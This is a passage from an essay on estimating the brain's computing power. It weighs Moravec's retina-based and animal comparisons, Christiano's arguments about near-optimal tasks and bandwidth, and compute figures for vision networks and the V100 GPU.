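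Finding a program can also take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, another network that labels pictures, uses about 10^10 FLOPs per picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. The average computer of 1991 would have needed more than 30,000 years to do that training (own calculation). The poor vision of robots at the time was therefore a bad guide to how much computation vision requires. A computer a thousand times faster than that average could have labelled ten pictures a second with EfficientNet-B2, but nobody had the program or could have afforded to train it.

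The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the known programs may use far more computation than necessary, as Deep Blue probably did. More efficient programs would raise the ratios in the table, while harder tasks would probably have lower ones.

### What a fair test would take

A fair test needs a task that uses most of the brain and that the brain does by nearly the best possible method. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano expected such tasks to exist because the brain does so many tasks, with so many kinds of input, that at least one of its methods is likely to use much of the brain's capacity and be within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best.

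Christiano made the comparison with a computer from the 1960s. The machine was slow, but many of its algorithms, such as those for sorting, were close to the best possible. Even a crude method can be nearly the best for some inputs. To find out whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can ever be true, a computer can try all 2^n combinations. Cleverer methods are much faster for many formulas, but computer scientists roughly agree that no method is much faster for every formula. His argument makes it plausible that a suitable task exists, but it doesn't identify one.

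Keeping most of the brain busy is a hard condition for a task to meet. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. Very few people lack one. Some reports describe their intelligence as hardly affected, but other patients have serious problems with movement or thinking. In a study of people who had half of the brain removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53. People therefore don't seem to need the whole brain for an intelligence test, although the epilepsy may already have damaged the half that the surgeons treated. Carlsmith still expects that some tasks need most of the brain, and suggests that neurosurgery or calligraphy might depend on the cerebellum.

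The tester would also have to know which program for the task uses the least computing, or have a proof that no program could use much less. Such proofs are rare, and even for logical formulas computer scientists have only a rough consensus about how much computing is needed. Without a proof, a test can show that a given amount of computing is enough, but not that the task requires that much.

Choosing a task that the brain does very well creates the opposite problem from choosing arithmetic. Anders Sandberg, who also commented in Hanson, objected that the retina is highly optimised, so an estimate scaled up from it could be badly off. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another part of the nervous system if he knew one with a convincing counterpart in computing. Because vision is so important, the retina may do more computing for its size than the rest of the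 brain, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and if that limited its design, the estimate would be too low.

Comparing robots with animals would leave arithmetic out of the test, and Moravec often does this, but his comparisons have changed over the years. In 1991 he equated a billion operations per second with the brainpower of a reptile. By 2000 he equated it with that of a guppy, and in 2008 he gave the guppy ten times as much. A fair test would have to specify what the guppy can do before anyone built the robot.

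Trying a proposed test on a machine whose power is already known would also help. Christiano thought that a sound method should rate the V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors, and counting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Judging a machine by how fast it does arithmetic works for the V100 but fails for Deep Blue, because it doesn't count Deep Blue's chess chips. Relying on either method for a brain would be rash, because people understand brains much less well than either machine.

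Sandberg suggested another count, based on spikes passing between small groups of neurons, which gave 10^16 events per second. Moravec replied in Hanson that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". By that standard, a person who multiplies 47 by 68 has done one multiplication, however many spikes it took, and the brain's rating in operations per second has to come from other tasks.

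Christiano also suggested a comparison that doesn't depend on any task, based on how much information the brain and a computer can move internally. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 over short ones. The V100 moves about 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. With no other evidence, he would guess that the brain's computing power is also below or comparable to the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. This assumes that brains and chips divide their resources between computing and moving information in similar proportions. Those proportions vary even among chips. Traditional processors do much less computing for the information they move, so a comparison with them would give the brain a very low rating.
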